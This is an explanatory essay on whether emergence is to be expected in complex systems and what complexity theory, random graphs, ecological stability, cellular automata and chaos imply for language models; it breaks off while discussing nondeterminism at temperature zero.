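# Is emergent behaviour to be expected in any complex system, and what does complexity theory say about language models?

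## What emergence means, and two claims that are often confused

Emergence occurs when a whole has properties that its parts lack. For example, a traffic jam takes many cars, and an ant colony functions without any ant having a plan of it. Traffic and ant colonies are complex systems, which have many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to work out by studying each part alone. In recent years people have applied the idea of emergence to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They often argue from a general law that any sufficiently complicated system will surprise its makers, and conclude that language models will too because they are very complicated. In 2023 the technology site Stuff called emergent behaviour inevitable in anything that "becomes complicated enough".

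The law confuses two claims. The first is a general expectation that some new and unforeseen behaviour will appear. The second is a specific prediction that a named ability will appear at a stated model size or by a stated date. People easily move from the first to the second, because anyone who accepts that surprises are inevitable will want to know which ones, but evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second. The article in Stuff, for example, makes only the general claim. It calls surprises inevitable but allows that the next one might solve humanity's problems or might amount to learning Norwegian.

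Ordinary traffic shows how much the two can differ. In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) had students drive identical small cars around a 314-metre ring in a Japanese baseball stadium, at a target speed of 30 km/h. Traffic flowed with 25 cars or fewer, but jams formed with 28 or more, although the flat, uniform track had no bottleneck to cause them. In one run, a jam of nearly stationary cars moved backwards around the ring at about 20 km/h, while every driver in it was trying to go forwards.

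Anyone who puts 34 cars on that track can therefore safely expect a jam, but cannot tell from the number of cars which driver will brake first or when. The team did not try to forecast that. Between 28 and 30 cars, even whether there is a jam cannot be predicted from the number alone, because the team recorded both free and jammed flow at the same density. Knowing that traffic is complex would not have been enough to predict the threshold either. On the first day, the drivers were so cautious that variation in speed did not grow with the number of cars, even with 40 on the track, and the team left most of that day's runs out of the main analysis. The threshold they found was between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per metre, which agrees with the figure for real expressways after an allowance for their higher speeds. Specific predictions about complex systems are therefore possible, but this one required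 an experiment on the particular system.

### Anderson, Bedau and Chalmers

Much of the modern discussion goes back to *More Is Different*, in which the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that someone who had those laws could start from them and rebuild the world. His first example is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip. The laws of physics are the same for this pyramid and for the same pyramid turned inside out, and ammonia's behaviour reflects that symmetry, with the nitrogen passing through the base and back some thirty billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and although in theory it must flip too, nobody had observed it doing so at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms, made by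 a living organism, keeps its handedness permanently.

The laws stayed the same as the molecules got bigger, but at some point the symmetry of the laws stopped being a useful guide to what a molecule does. Anderson concluded that new properties appear at each level of complexity and need research of their own. This general expectation helps little with particular cases. In his account of superconductivity (the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold materials), physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed 30 years before anyone explained it.

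In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau gave emergence a definition exact enough to apply. He starts from a system with a microdynamic, a rule that fixes how the parts change from one moment to the next, and a macrostate, a property of the whole built entirely out of the states of its parts. The macrostate is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the external conditions (such as the starting state), but only by simulation, which means running the rule step by step. Even a vastly faster calculator would still have to go through the steps, an idea close to what Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility.

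Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step. A living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of its neighbours were alive. These are the only rules, but they don't make it obvious whether the R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, will grow for ever. It spreads outward, throwing off debris, and after 1,103 steps it settles into a region of 51 by 109 cells. When Bedau wrote, the only known way to find this out was to run the pattern. He admitted he had no proof that a shortcut is impossible, and based the claim on experience with such patterns.

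The glider, a five-cell shape that moves diagonally across the grid in the same game, is a more useful case for thinking about prediction. In general, one has to run a random starting pattern to find out whether it will soon produce a glider. But an observer who runs many random patterns can measure how often gliders appear, and can then estimate with some accuracy the probability that the next one will produce a glider.

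Bedau regards weak emergence as the rule rather than the exception, and he mentions that some researchers build it into the definition of a complex adaptive system. If they are right to, the popular law that complex systems show emergence is true, but only by definition. Bedau was content with a concept that covers many uninteresting cases. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, wants a narrower one, which requires a macrostate to be compressible as well as resistant to derivation. A macrostate is compressible if some description much shorter than the full list of details captures it.

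In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it could not be deduced from the low-level facts even in principle, and weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected given the low-level principles. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. Consciousness aside, the strong sense doesn't apply to a language model. A computer calculates each output from stored numbers and an input (plus some random draws), so anyone who has all of these can derive the output by repeating the calculation.

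The two versions of weak emergence are easy to confuse. Bedau's concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone knows of them. Chalmers's depends on the observer, and in an early note attached to the same text he calls emergence a psychological property. An ability that surprised engineers one year may stop counting as emergent on Chalmers's version once they have learned to expect it, but its status on Bedau's version would not change.

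### Yudkowsky's objection, and what remains of the word

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and the dangers of AI, argues that the noun "emergence" explains nothing. The usual definition, high-level behaviour arising from the interaction of low-level parts, fits everything larger than a quark. Learning that intelligence is "an emergent phenomenon" doesn't let anyone make new predictions about minds. Yudkowsky suggests deleting the word "emergent" from a sentence and checking whether any information is lost. He doesn't object to using the verb, as in "chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms", because that phrase refers to a detailed model, quantum electrodynamics, which people can judge on its merits.

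The objection mostly succeeds against the popular law, because "language models are complex, so they will show emergence" would fit almost any list of abilities, appearing in any order.

Yudkowsky's objection is weaker when applied to the word "emergence" itself. Commenters on *Is Emergence Magic?*, a 2025 reply to him on the forum LessWrong, brought up an old exchange in which one reader had offered superconductivity as a perfect example of emergence. Yudkowsky answered that non-superconductivity was emergent too, and that this was the problem. Another reader replied that a lump of metal that does not superconduct consists of smaller lumps that do not superconduct either, so nothing new has appeared in the whole. If that is right, non-superconductivity is not emergent, and the word does exclude something.

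A better reply treats emergence as a claim about levels of description, which observation can support or refute. Its central operation is coarse-graining, which replaces many microscopic details with a few variables that still predict the system. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the example of a gas, where one groups together all the arrangements of molecules that produce the same temperature and pressure. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that anyone claiming emergence must at least identify coarse variables and use them to give a shorter description that still predicts the system without the underlying details. Fluid dynamics meets this standard because it predicts how water flows without tracking individual molecules. Such a claim can also fail. On the ring of cars, density alone predicts fairly well whether traffic flows, except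 between 28 and 30 cars, where one would need more information.

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) summarises work by Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi, who tried to quantify the gain by comparing a model's "effective information" before and after coarse-graining. Effective information is roughly the number of bits one learns about the next state by setting the present state at random. For example, suppose a machine has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it jumps to one of those three at random, and from state 4 it stays put. Its effective information is 2 − ¾ log₂ 3, or about 0.81 bits. If states 1, 2 and 3 are grouped into a single state A, the machine becomes perfectly predictable, because A always leads to A and 4 to 4, and its effective information rises to 1 bit.

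A sceptic can answer that the whole gain in this toy case comes from how the starting states are weighted, because the coarse version starts in state 4 half the time and the detailed version only a quarter of the time. The measure is therefore open to dispute, but both sides can calculate the quantity they disagree about, whereas Yudkowsky found no such quantity in the word "emergence" alone.

### Language models, and a looser use of the word

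A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, a computer picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and applies the function again.

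The parameters start out random. In training, a program works through an enormous quantity of text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and nudges the parameters so as to make that token more probable. The loss is the model's average error at this task. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it),

which would be zero for a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1. A scaling law is a fitted curve that gives the loss as a smooth function of scale, meaning the size of the model, the amount of training data or the computation spent on training. The usual shape is a power law: each tenfold increase in scale removes the same fraction of whatever loss is still removable.

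A scaling law therefore gives a specific prediction about loss. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on many tasks, but the law does not give the loss at which a model will be able to add three-digit numbers.

Engineers design a neural network and its training procedure, but they don't program in the rules of grammar or the fact that apples grow on trees. They find out what the network can do after training it. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, therefore describes every ability of a neural network as emergent in the older sense of the word. It distinguishes this from the newer usage in machine learning, where an emergent ability is one that appears suddenly and unpredictably as models grow.

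Even that usage varies. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, count at least four meanings among researchers. Some call a property emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model for it. Others mean nearly the opposite, a property the model picked up from its training text, which could simply be called "learned". A 2022 definition by Jason Wei and colleagues requires only that the ability be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. A stricter version adds that the change must be sharp and that nobody can predict where it will occur. Rogers and Luccioni criticise surprise as a criterion, since a chatbot should be expected to produce plausible chess moves when the web contains so many chess games. If "emergent" means only that the developers did not know what was in their data, they write, then training is "a very expensive method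 to discover what data exists on the Web". They grant that the philosophers' sense applies to language models, but say it applies just as well to a simple network that labels text as positive or negative.

Krakauer and colleagues go further and argue that suddenness is irrelevant to emergence. A program that lacks its final loop fails completely and then works as soon as a programmer adds it, but nobody would call that emergence. They also distinguish trained systems from crystals such as quartz, which produces a voltage under pressure although no one designed or trained it to. Training pushes a language model towards the very behaviour that people then call emergent. They conclude that test performance cannot establish whether a trained system shows emergence, and that researchers have to look inside the system for coarse variables that account for its behaviour.

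Krakauer and colleagues discuss one candidate, a network for the board game Othello. Researchers trained it only on sequences of legal moves and found what looked like a representation of the board inside it. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious even about this example, because another study described the same internals as a large collection of rules of thumb, and because there is only weak evidence that the network relies on the representation to predict legal moves.

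Most of what the press calls emergent would not meet this demanding standard. The standard is useful for understanding how a network works. But someone who worries that the next model will be able to break into computers wants to know whether and when that ability will appear, and has little reason to care whether a tidy internal variable comes with it. The looser sense of emergence, which stresses what nobody foresaw, correctly identifies that person's problem but doesn't help solve it.

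### Two fields called "complexity theory"

People arguing about language models often appeal to "complexity theory", a name that two different fields share. One is complex systems theory, the study of systems such as traffic, markets and ant colonies. It covers phase transitions (abrupt changes of state as one quantity varies smoothly, like the onset of jams on the ring), networks, self-organisation and chaos. Bedau's examples belong to this field, as does the work of the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, where David Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell are based.

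Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time, memory or communication a problem needs. A typical question is how the work of finding the shortest route for a delivery van grows as stops are added. Trying every order means checking about 3.6 million routes for 10 stops and more than two billion billion for 20. Complexity theorists study how much better than this any method can do.

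A system can be complex in the first sense even if each step takes little computation, which makes it simple in the second. The Game of Life produces patterns that nobody knows how to predict, yet updating the grid takes only a handful of operations per cell. The list of deliveries has no parts that interact or organise themselves, yet finding the best route may be more than a computer can manage. A theorem about hard problems is therefore no reason on its own to expect surprises from a large network, and an experiment on traffic jams does not establish any limit on what a network can compute.

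## What the mathematics of complex systems does and does not guarantee

Nobody has proved the popular law that a system with enough interacting parts must do something new, and cellular automata show that nobody could. A cellular automaton, such as the Game of Life, is a grid of cells that all change state by the same local rule. In the simplest kind, the cells form a single row, each is black or white, and a cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings and a rule sets the next colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255.

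Under rule 128, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. Every block of black cells therefore loses one cell from each end at each step, so a block of 101 cells is gone after 51 steps. A row of a billion cells does nothing more complex. Under rule 110, small structures travel along the row and collide in such varied ways that a suitable starting row can carry out any computation. The two rows can have the same number of cells and the same connections, so neither the number of parts nor the amount of interaction explains the difference in their behaviour.

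If we say the row under rule 128 is not really complex, because anyone can work out what it will do, the law is again true only by definition. We would have to find out that a system behaves in surprising ways before we could apply the law to it.

Researchers have looked for better signs of interesting behaviour than the number of parts. Wolfram sorted cellular automata into four classes, summarised in Israeli and Goldenfeld's *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. Class 1 settles into a steady state, class 2 produces repeating or nested patterns, class 3 looks random, and class 4 has local structures that move and interact. Sorting an automaton requires running it first and is partly a matter of judgement. Christopher Langton tried to predict the behaviour from the rule itself, using the fraction of its entries that do not lead to the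 blank state. He found class 4 behaviour in a narrow middle range and proposed that systems capable of computation lie at the "edge of chaos", between the simple and the chaotic. This would have been close to a general law, but later researchers criticised it.

Mathematicians have instead proved theorems about particular kinds of system, under assumptions that one can check.

### The random graph

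In a simple random graph, each pair of n nodes is linked with the same small probability p, independently of the other pairs. Each node has c = p(n − 1) links on average, which is called the mean degree. If c is small, the links form many small clusters. If c is large enough, one cluster, called the giant component, contains a fixed share of the nodes, however big the graph is.

Mark Newman's review, *The structure and function of complex networks*, gives a short derivation of that share. Let S be the share of nodes in the giant component, and let u = 1 − S be the probability that a random node is outside it. A node is outside only if all its neighbours are, so a node with k neighbours is outside with probability uᵏ. In a large graph a node has k neighbours with probability cᵏe⁻ᶜ/k! (the Poisson distribution). Averaging uᵏ over these probabilities gives u = e^(−c(1−u)), and therefore

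S = 1 − e^(−cS).

This equation always has the solution S = 0. To find when there is a second solution, *A tutorial on networks in social systems* (2023) compares the two sides as graphs. The left side is a straight line of slope 1. The right side is a curve that leaves zero with slope c and then flattens. If c is 1 or less, the curve never rises above the line and there is no giant component. If c is more than 1, the curve starts above the line and crosses it as it flattens. The crossing is at about S = 0.18 for c = 1.1, 0.58 for c = 1.5 and 0.80 for c = 2.

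Anyone can make this specific prediction before drawing a single link. Even an observer who doesn't know the equation can get a warning from the cluster sizes. Below the threshold, a random node belongs to a cluster of 1/(1 − c) nodes on average, which is 2 at c = 0.5, 10 at c = 0.9 and 100 at c = 0.99. Plotting one divided by this average against c gives a straight line that reaches zero exactly where the giant component appears.

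The equation doesn't predict which nodes will join. At c = 1.5, every node has the same 58% chance until the links are drawn. Knowing how many links a node has makes the prediction much better. At c = 2, a node with no links is certainly outside, while a node with one link has an 80% chance of being inside and one with three has a 99% chance.

The threshold also depends on the links being random. If the links tie the nodes into separate triangles, the mean degree is 2 but no cluster has more than three members. If the nodes form separate groups of 100, each linked to every other node in its group, the mean degree is 99 and there is still no giant component. Newman also considers a less artificial case, in which the proportion of nodes with k links falls off as k^(−α). A giant component then exists only if α is below about 3.48, which corresponds to a mean degree of about 1.2 instead of 1.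 He adds that few people take the simple random graph seriously as a model of real networks, which tend to have tight groups of neighbours and a few nodes with very many links. To calculate the threshold for a real network, one would first have to measure how its nodes are linked.

Leo Kadanoff points out in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) that phase transitions in the strict sense occur only in infinite systems. In a finite magnet the change is very steep but continuous, and it gets steeper as the magnet gets bigger. Random graphs behave similarly. At c = 1 the largest cluster has on the order of n^(2/3) nodes, which is roughly 10% of a graph with a thousand nodes but only 0.1% of one with a billion. The threshold is therefore sharper in the bigger graph, although even in an infinite graph the giant component's share grows from zero without a jump.

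### May's condition

Robert May's theorem is the best-known attempt to describe how complexity affects systems in general. Ecologists had long believed that "complexity begets stability", as Dunne recounts in *Diversity/Complexity/Stability*. In 1972 May, a physicist turned ecologist, argued the opposite in a paper that *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) calls something of a polemic.

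May imagined n species at an equilibrium, where their numbers stay constant. Each species on its own would recover from a small disturbance, and he chose the unit of time so that all of them recover at rate 1. He then added interactions at random. The connectance C is the probability that one given species affects another. The strengths of these effects average zero, because some help and others harm, and σ is their standard deviation. With these definitions, the system almost certainly recovers from small disturbances if

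σ√(nC) < 1,

and almost certainly does not if the left side is greater than 1, provided that n is large. Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable? Revisited*, gives the same condition for any rate of recovery d, with d in place of the 1.

The proof uses eigenvalues, numbers that give the rate at which each pattern of disturbance grows or dies away. Without interactions they all equal −1, so every disturbance dies away. Random interactions scatter them over a disc in the complex plane, centred on −1 with radius σ√(nC). *Complex systems in Ecology* (2022) traces this radius to a result by the mathematician Jean Ginibre. Once the radius exceeds 1, the disc extends past zero and some pattern of disturbance grows.

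Suppose C is 0.1 and σ is 0.25. With 100 species, σ√(nC) is 0.25 × √10, or about 0.79, and the system is stable. With 200 species, it is 0.25 × √20, or about 1.12, and the system is unstable. The boundary is at 160 species.

Adding parts does bring on an abrupt change in this theorem, but the result gives little reason to expect new abilities. The change is the loss of an equilibrium that May assumed to exist. The condition does not determine whether the species then settle at other numbers, fluctuate forever or die out, because the calculation holds only close to the equilibrium.

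The theorem also depends on the interactions being random. May noted that 12 species with a connectance of 15% are almost never stable, whereas 35% of such systems are stable if the links all fall within three separate groups of four. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (2012), Allesina and Tang studied predator-prey pairs, in which the two species have opposite effects on each other. Thorne gives their stability condition as σ√(nC)(1 + ρ) < 1, where ρ is the correlation between the two effects and is negative for predators and prey. If ρ is −0.5, the boundary in the example above moves from 160 species to 640. Allesina and Tang conclude that stable predator-prey networks can be arbitrarily large if the pairs are tightly enough coupled, but they found that imposing the structure of real food webs on these networks made stability less likely.

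Thorne's own contribution removes the randomness. He splits each interaction into a balanced part, in which the predator gains what the prey loses, and a leftover imbalance. The balanced part, however strong, does not affect the result of a standard test for stability. If there is no imbalance, the system is stable at any size. Thorne does not think this refutes May, whose result still describes what typically happens in systems without structure. He thinks ecologists should ask which structures allow a system to stay stable as it grows.

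### Systems that size makes more predictable

Some systems become more predictable as they grow. *Prediction* (2010) points out that the air molecules in an office bounce off one another so chaotically that nobody could follow one past a few collisions. But a room holds more than 10²⁵ molecules, and random variations in an average shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of parts. The share of molecules in the left half of the room therefore strays from one half by less than one part in a trillion. In a box with only four molecules, by contrast, all four would be on the same side an eighth of the time.

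The mathematician Warren Weaver based a classification on this fact in *Science and Complexity* (1948), which uses a billiard table as an example. Nineteenth-century mechanics can predict the path of one ball, and with effort those of two or three, but ten or fifteen balls are too much work. The problem becomes easier with millions of balls on an enormous table, if one asks about averages, such as how many balls hit a stretch of the rail each second. Weaver calls this disorganised complexity. Each of very many variables behaves erratically, but the whole has orderly average properties, and the predictions improve as the number of variables rises.

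Life insurance works in the same way, although nobody has a theory of when a particular customer will die. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance of dying this year. A company with 100 customers expects one death, give or take one. A company with a million expects 10,000, give or take about 100, which is an error of only 1%.

These predictions rely on disorder. If somebody lined up Weaver's billiard balls and set them all rolling in parallel, they would never collide, and the usual averages would be wrong. An epidemic makes an insurer's averages wrong too, because the deaths no longer happen independently.

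Weaver saw a large class of problems, between the few variables of mechanics and the disorder of gases, that science had hardly touched. He called them problems of organised complexity. They involve a sizeable number of factors that depend on one another in ways that are not random, so nobody can follow them all and averaging loses what matters. His examples include what determines the price of wheat and why a substance can be a poison while its mirror image, made of the same atoms, is harmless. He hoped that the new electronic computers and teams drawn from several sciences would make such problems manageable within 50 years.

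Weaver's distinction explains why size alone is a poor guide to emergence. A gas has emergent properties in the coarse-graining sense, but a larger gas is more predictable. In an organised system, an additional part can matter a great deal or not at all, depending on where it goes. Krakauer and colleagues draw a related distinction between crystals and trained systems. We need to compare models of different sizes to learn how far trained networks resemble the systems studied in physics.

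### Irreducible and undecidable systems

Wolfram used computational irreducibility to make a much larger claim than Bedau's. An automaton is computationally irreducible if no method of finding its state after a million steps is far faster than running it for a million steps. Based on numerical experiments, Wolfram conjectured that most automata in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible. He also argued that irreducible systems are common in nature, and that this is why physicists have made so little progress with complex systems.

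Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, replied that physicists rarely want every detail. They grouped the cells of an automaton into blocks of N and looked for ways to replace each block with a single coarse cell. They required that running the original for N steps and then simplifying give exactly the same row as simplifying first and then running a coarse automaton for one step. They succeeded with 240 of the 256 elementary rules.

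Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each group of three cells with one coarse cell, black only if all three were black. The coarse row obeys rule 128, which shrinks every black block. One can therefore predict how fast a large black region will disappear without tracking the random-looking pattern.

This does not refute Wolfram, since nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of such a proof for only one elementary rule, rule 110, and they call their own best result for that rule trivial. It shows that the pattern white, black, white, black, white can appear in the starting row but never afterwards, so one can predict its absence from every later row. They found a better example in a universal automaton with 14 states, designed by Albert and Culik. It reduces to a coarse automaton with four states that never change,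 which capture three kinds of lasting structure in the original. But Albert and Culik had left parts of the rule table blank, and the reduction works when one fills the blanks with the instruction to leave a cell unchanged.

Israeli and Goldenfeld then conjectured that almost every automaton has a predictable coarse version if the blocks are large enough. Their evidence is numerical, and in much of it the prediction is again only that some pattern will be absent. In another test, they ruled out such lopsided simplifications by requiring half of the block states to map to each colour. Simple rules could still be simplified nearly every time. They could not simplify sixteen elementary rules, and did not know whether a faster computer would have helped.

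Their reply is enough to show that "unpredictable" does not follow from "irreducible". But the simplification is not guaranteed to preserve the particular feature someone wants to know about. The search finds whichever coarse descriptions work, and those may have nothing to do with that feature.

Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, proved that even an average can be impossible to compute. They studied the Ising lattice, a standard model of a magnet in which each point of a grid is in state 0 or 1 and interacts only with its nearest neighbours. They used an infinite grid in which the same block of interactions repeats. They designed the block so that, at the lattice's lowest possible energy, successive layers represent successive steps of a cellular automaton. An external magnetic field along one edge sets the starting row.

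Some automata can carry out any computation, and Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Such questions are called undecidable. Gu and colleagues inserted extra blocks that become strongly magnetised or not depending on what the automaton does, so that anyone who knew the magnetisation of the whole lattice could answer an undecidable question. Therefore no general method can calculate the magnetisation of every such lattice from its interactions, even though magnetisation is only the proportion of points in state 1. For at least one such lattice, nobody can prove what the magnetisation is.

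This result is the closest mathematics comes to strong emergence in Chalmers's sense. It is compatible with what Israeli and Goldenfeld claim, which is only that some irreducible systems have predictable averages.

The proof requires an infinite lattice, because a computer could in principle try every arrangement of a finite one and pick the arrangement with the lowest energy. Gu and colleagues accept this, but answer that physicists also need infinite systems to define phase transitions, which are indispensable for understanding real materials. That is a fair defence of infinite models in physics, but it doesn't make the undecidability result apply to a finite object such as a language model, which has finitely many parameters and a limit on input length. The lattices in the proof are also specially built to behave like computers, and the proof leaves many ordinary ones solvable. Undecidability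 also concerns only what people can work out about a system, so it gives no reason to expect the system to do anything remarkable.

### The minimum-circuit argument

The essay *Why do LLMs have emergent properties?*, which appeared on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog in 2025, tries to derive the abrupt appearance of abilities from the number of components a task requires. Its main example is a circuit that adds one to a number between 0 and 255, stored as eight binary digits, with 255 going back to 0. The circuit consists of logic gates, simple components that each take one or two binary digits and output one. There is a smallest number of gates, K, with which a circuit can do this, so no circuit with K − 1 gates can.

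The essay then compares a language model's parameters to a limited supply of gates that training has to divide among many tasks. As models grow, more gates become available for each task, until there are enough for a circuit that performs it accurately. From the outside, the ability seems to appear suddenly. The essay presents this as a plausibility argument, not a proof.

The first step is sound. Any task that some circuit can perform has a smallest circuit, so there is a threshold size for performing it perfectly. But performance can rise well before that threshold. A single gate that flips the last digit gives the right answer for all 128 even numbers. A circuit that handles the last two digits correctly and copies the rest is right 75% of the time. Each further digit halves the remaining errors, so a circuit that handles seven digits is right for 254 of the 256 numbers. The essay raises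 a similar objection and answers that partial success is worthless to a user who needs every number to be right. That is true, but the abruptness then comes from the user's requirement, because the circuits themselves improve step by step.

A reader made a comparable complaint about another of the essay's examples, the melting of ice. Ice seems to melt suddenly as the temperature rises, but it melts gradually as heat is added, because it absorbs a great deal of heat while staying at 0 °C. Wayne Joubert agreed about the physics in a reply in the comments.

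Knowing that K exists also doesn't tell us its value. The essay mentions the standard design for adding one, a chain of eight small adders, but leaves open whether a more unusual circuit uses fewer gates. Checking every possibility is infeasible even at this size, because there are more than 10⁴² ways to connect just 20 two-input gates of a single type, one after another, to eight inputs. Finding K for a language model would also require knowing how much of the budget the other tasks take up, which depends on the training data.

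A model with fewer than K gates available cannot have the ability, but a model with far more may also lack it, because training may not find a circuit that works. The essay itself cites evidence that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", partial rules that each cover some cases, rather than with anything close to the best circuit. A model that learns this way should improve gradually as it adds rules, and it might need many more parameters than K suggests.

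For some abilities, there is no definite circuit to look for. The essay's example is writing a short story every year that catches the mood of the time and becomes a runaway hit. We can list the adder's 256 correct answers in advance, but not the stories that will be hits, because whether next year's story is a hit depends on next year's readers.

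## Chaos and how far it makes language models unpredictable

Chaos is another common reason for expecting complex systems to surprise us. In a chaotic system, a fixed rule determines everything that happens, but tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across this in the early 1960s when he restarted a computer simulation of the weather from numbers rounded from six decimal places to three. The new run soon bore no resemblance to the old one. In 1963 he published a simpler example, a three-variable model of how air circulates above a warm surface. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) notes that this sensitivity limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather, however accurate the measurements. The same limit applies to AI forecasters.

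### Errors that double at every step

An even simpler example has one variable, a number x between 0 and 1 that is repeatedly replaced with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, x becomes 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994. This rule is a case of the logistic map, a model of insect populations. Robert May, who also derived the stability condition for ecosystems, made the map famous in 1976.

To see what happens to errors, write x as sin²θ. Then 1 − x is cos²θ, and

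4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ).

Each step therefore doubles the angle θ, along with any error in it. The error in x grows less evenly. Starting from x = 0.3, a small error grows 1.6-fold in the first step and 2.7-fold in the second, then shrinks to less than a third of its size in the third. Over a long run, though, the error doubles on average at each step.

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures this growth. It is the long-run average, per step, of the natural logarithm of the factor by which a tiny error grows. Here it is ln 2, or about 0.69, and a positive value means that nearby states separate exponentially. An error of size δ fills the whole range after about

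n = ln(1/δ) / λ

steps. For an error of 10⁻¹⁰, that is 23.0 / 0.69, or about 33 steps. Someone who went to the trouble of measuring the starting value to 20 decimal places instead of 10 would gain only another 33.

Nobody could predict the thousandth value of x from a measurement like that, but we can easily predict how often x will fall in a given range. For almost every starting point, the angle (folded back to between 0° and 90°) is spread evenly over its range in the long run. Since sin² 30° is ¼ and sin² 60° is ¾, x spends a third of its time below ¼, a third between ¼ and ¾, and a third above ¾. Weather and climate differ in the same way. We can't forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but we can be confident that July will be warmer than January.

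The logistic map also shows that chaos is different from emergence, because it is chaotic but has no interacting parts from which anything could emerge. A row of cells under rule 128 does have interacting parts, yet it stays orderly however long it is.

Emergence can even create order instead of chaos. Farid describes metronomes on a board that is free to roll. Each metronome moves the board slightly, the board's motion affects the others, and they end up ticking together. No single metronome has this collective rhythm. In the standard model of such systems, the metronomes begin to synchronise when their interaction reaches a critical strength, which one can calculate from how much their natural speeds vary.

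### Small changes in training

Farid points out that small differences could grow in three repeated processes: the steps of training, generating text token by token, and the forward pass, in which the network sends numbers through its layers to produce a single token. The evidence is better for some of these than for others.

The best-known evidence concerns training. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer network to sort small photographs into ten categories, using 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Training normally has several sources of randomness, including the starting weights (the parameters that training adjusts), the order of the images and the rounding in low-level software. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks that differed in only one of these. Then they changed nothing between runs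 except one randomly chosen starting weight, which they altered by the smallest amount the computer could represent, on the order of 10⁻¹⁰.

In one pair of runs, this change produced an accuracy gap of 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training images, 2.33 points after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, after 500 passes, the gap had almost closed, with the original network scoring 90.0% and the altered one 90.12%.

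In the 100 runs, the standard deviation of the final accuracy was 0.21 points with the tiny change and 0.23 with completely new starting weights. Two networks that began with almost identical weights classified 10.6% of the test images differently, compared with 10.7% for two that began with unrelated weights. The tiny change was therefore about as disruptive as a full restart, but both mainly changed which images a network got wrong and hardly affected its overall accuracy.

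Summers and Dinneen found the same in a small language model of an older type. Its loss was about 4.32, and changing one weight produced a standard deviation in loss equivalent to only about 0.0025. But pairs of these models still disagreed on 17.7% of their predictions. The experiments did not include transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots. In networks without a hidden layer, which are linear, changing one weight did not alter any test predictions.

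Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all randomness from training and made one small change at a chosen moment. Early in training, changing a single weight sent two otherwise identical runs towards different solutions. The effect shrank quickly as they made the change later in training. Summers and Dinneen had found a slower decline, and nearly the full variation in accuracy remained even when they introduced randomness only after 50 passes through the training data. This may be because their randomness, once introduced, continued to the end of training.

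Whether this is chaos in the strict sense is less clear. Farid gives a toy example in which training can certainly be chaotic. The model has one parameter, u, and its loss is (u² − 1)²/4, which is lowest at u = 1 and u = −1. Each training step moves u downhill by the slope times a step size η, so u becomes u − ηu(u² − 1). If η is below 1, u can settle at one of the two best values. As η increases above 1, u overshoots and alternates between two values, then cycles through four, then eight. Near η = 1.6, u jumps irregularly and crosses between the two valleys in the loss.

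The growth looks much weaker in real networks. Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between two runs' weights did not grow exponentially, as it would in a simple chaotic system. Farid trained a very small transformer without randomness, then measured how fast tiny differences grew as training continued. The largest growth factor was between 0.9998 and 1.019 per two steps. At the top of that range, a difference would take about 74 steps to double, compared with one step in the logistic map. Training is very sensitive to its early conditions, so the comparison with chaos is useful, but nobody has shown that the training of a large language model has a positive Lyapunov exponent.

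### Different answers at temperature zero

A chatbot's answers normally vary because the software picks tokens at random, which has nothing to do with chaos. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't.

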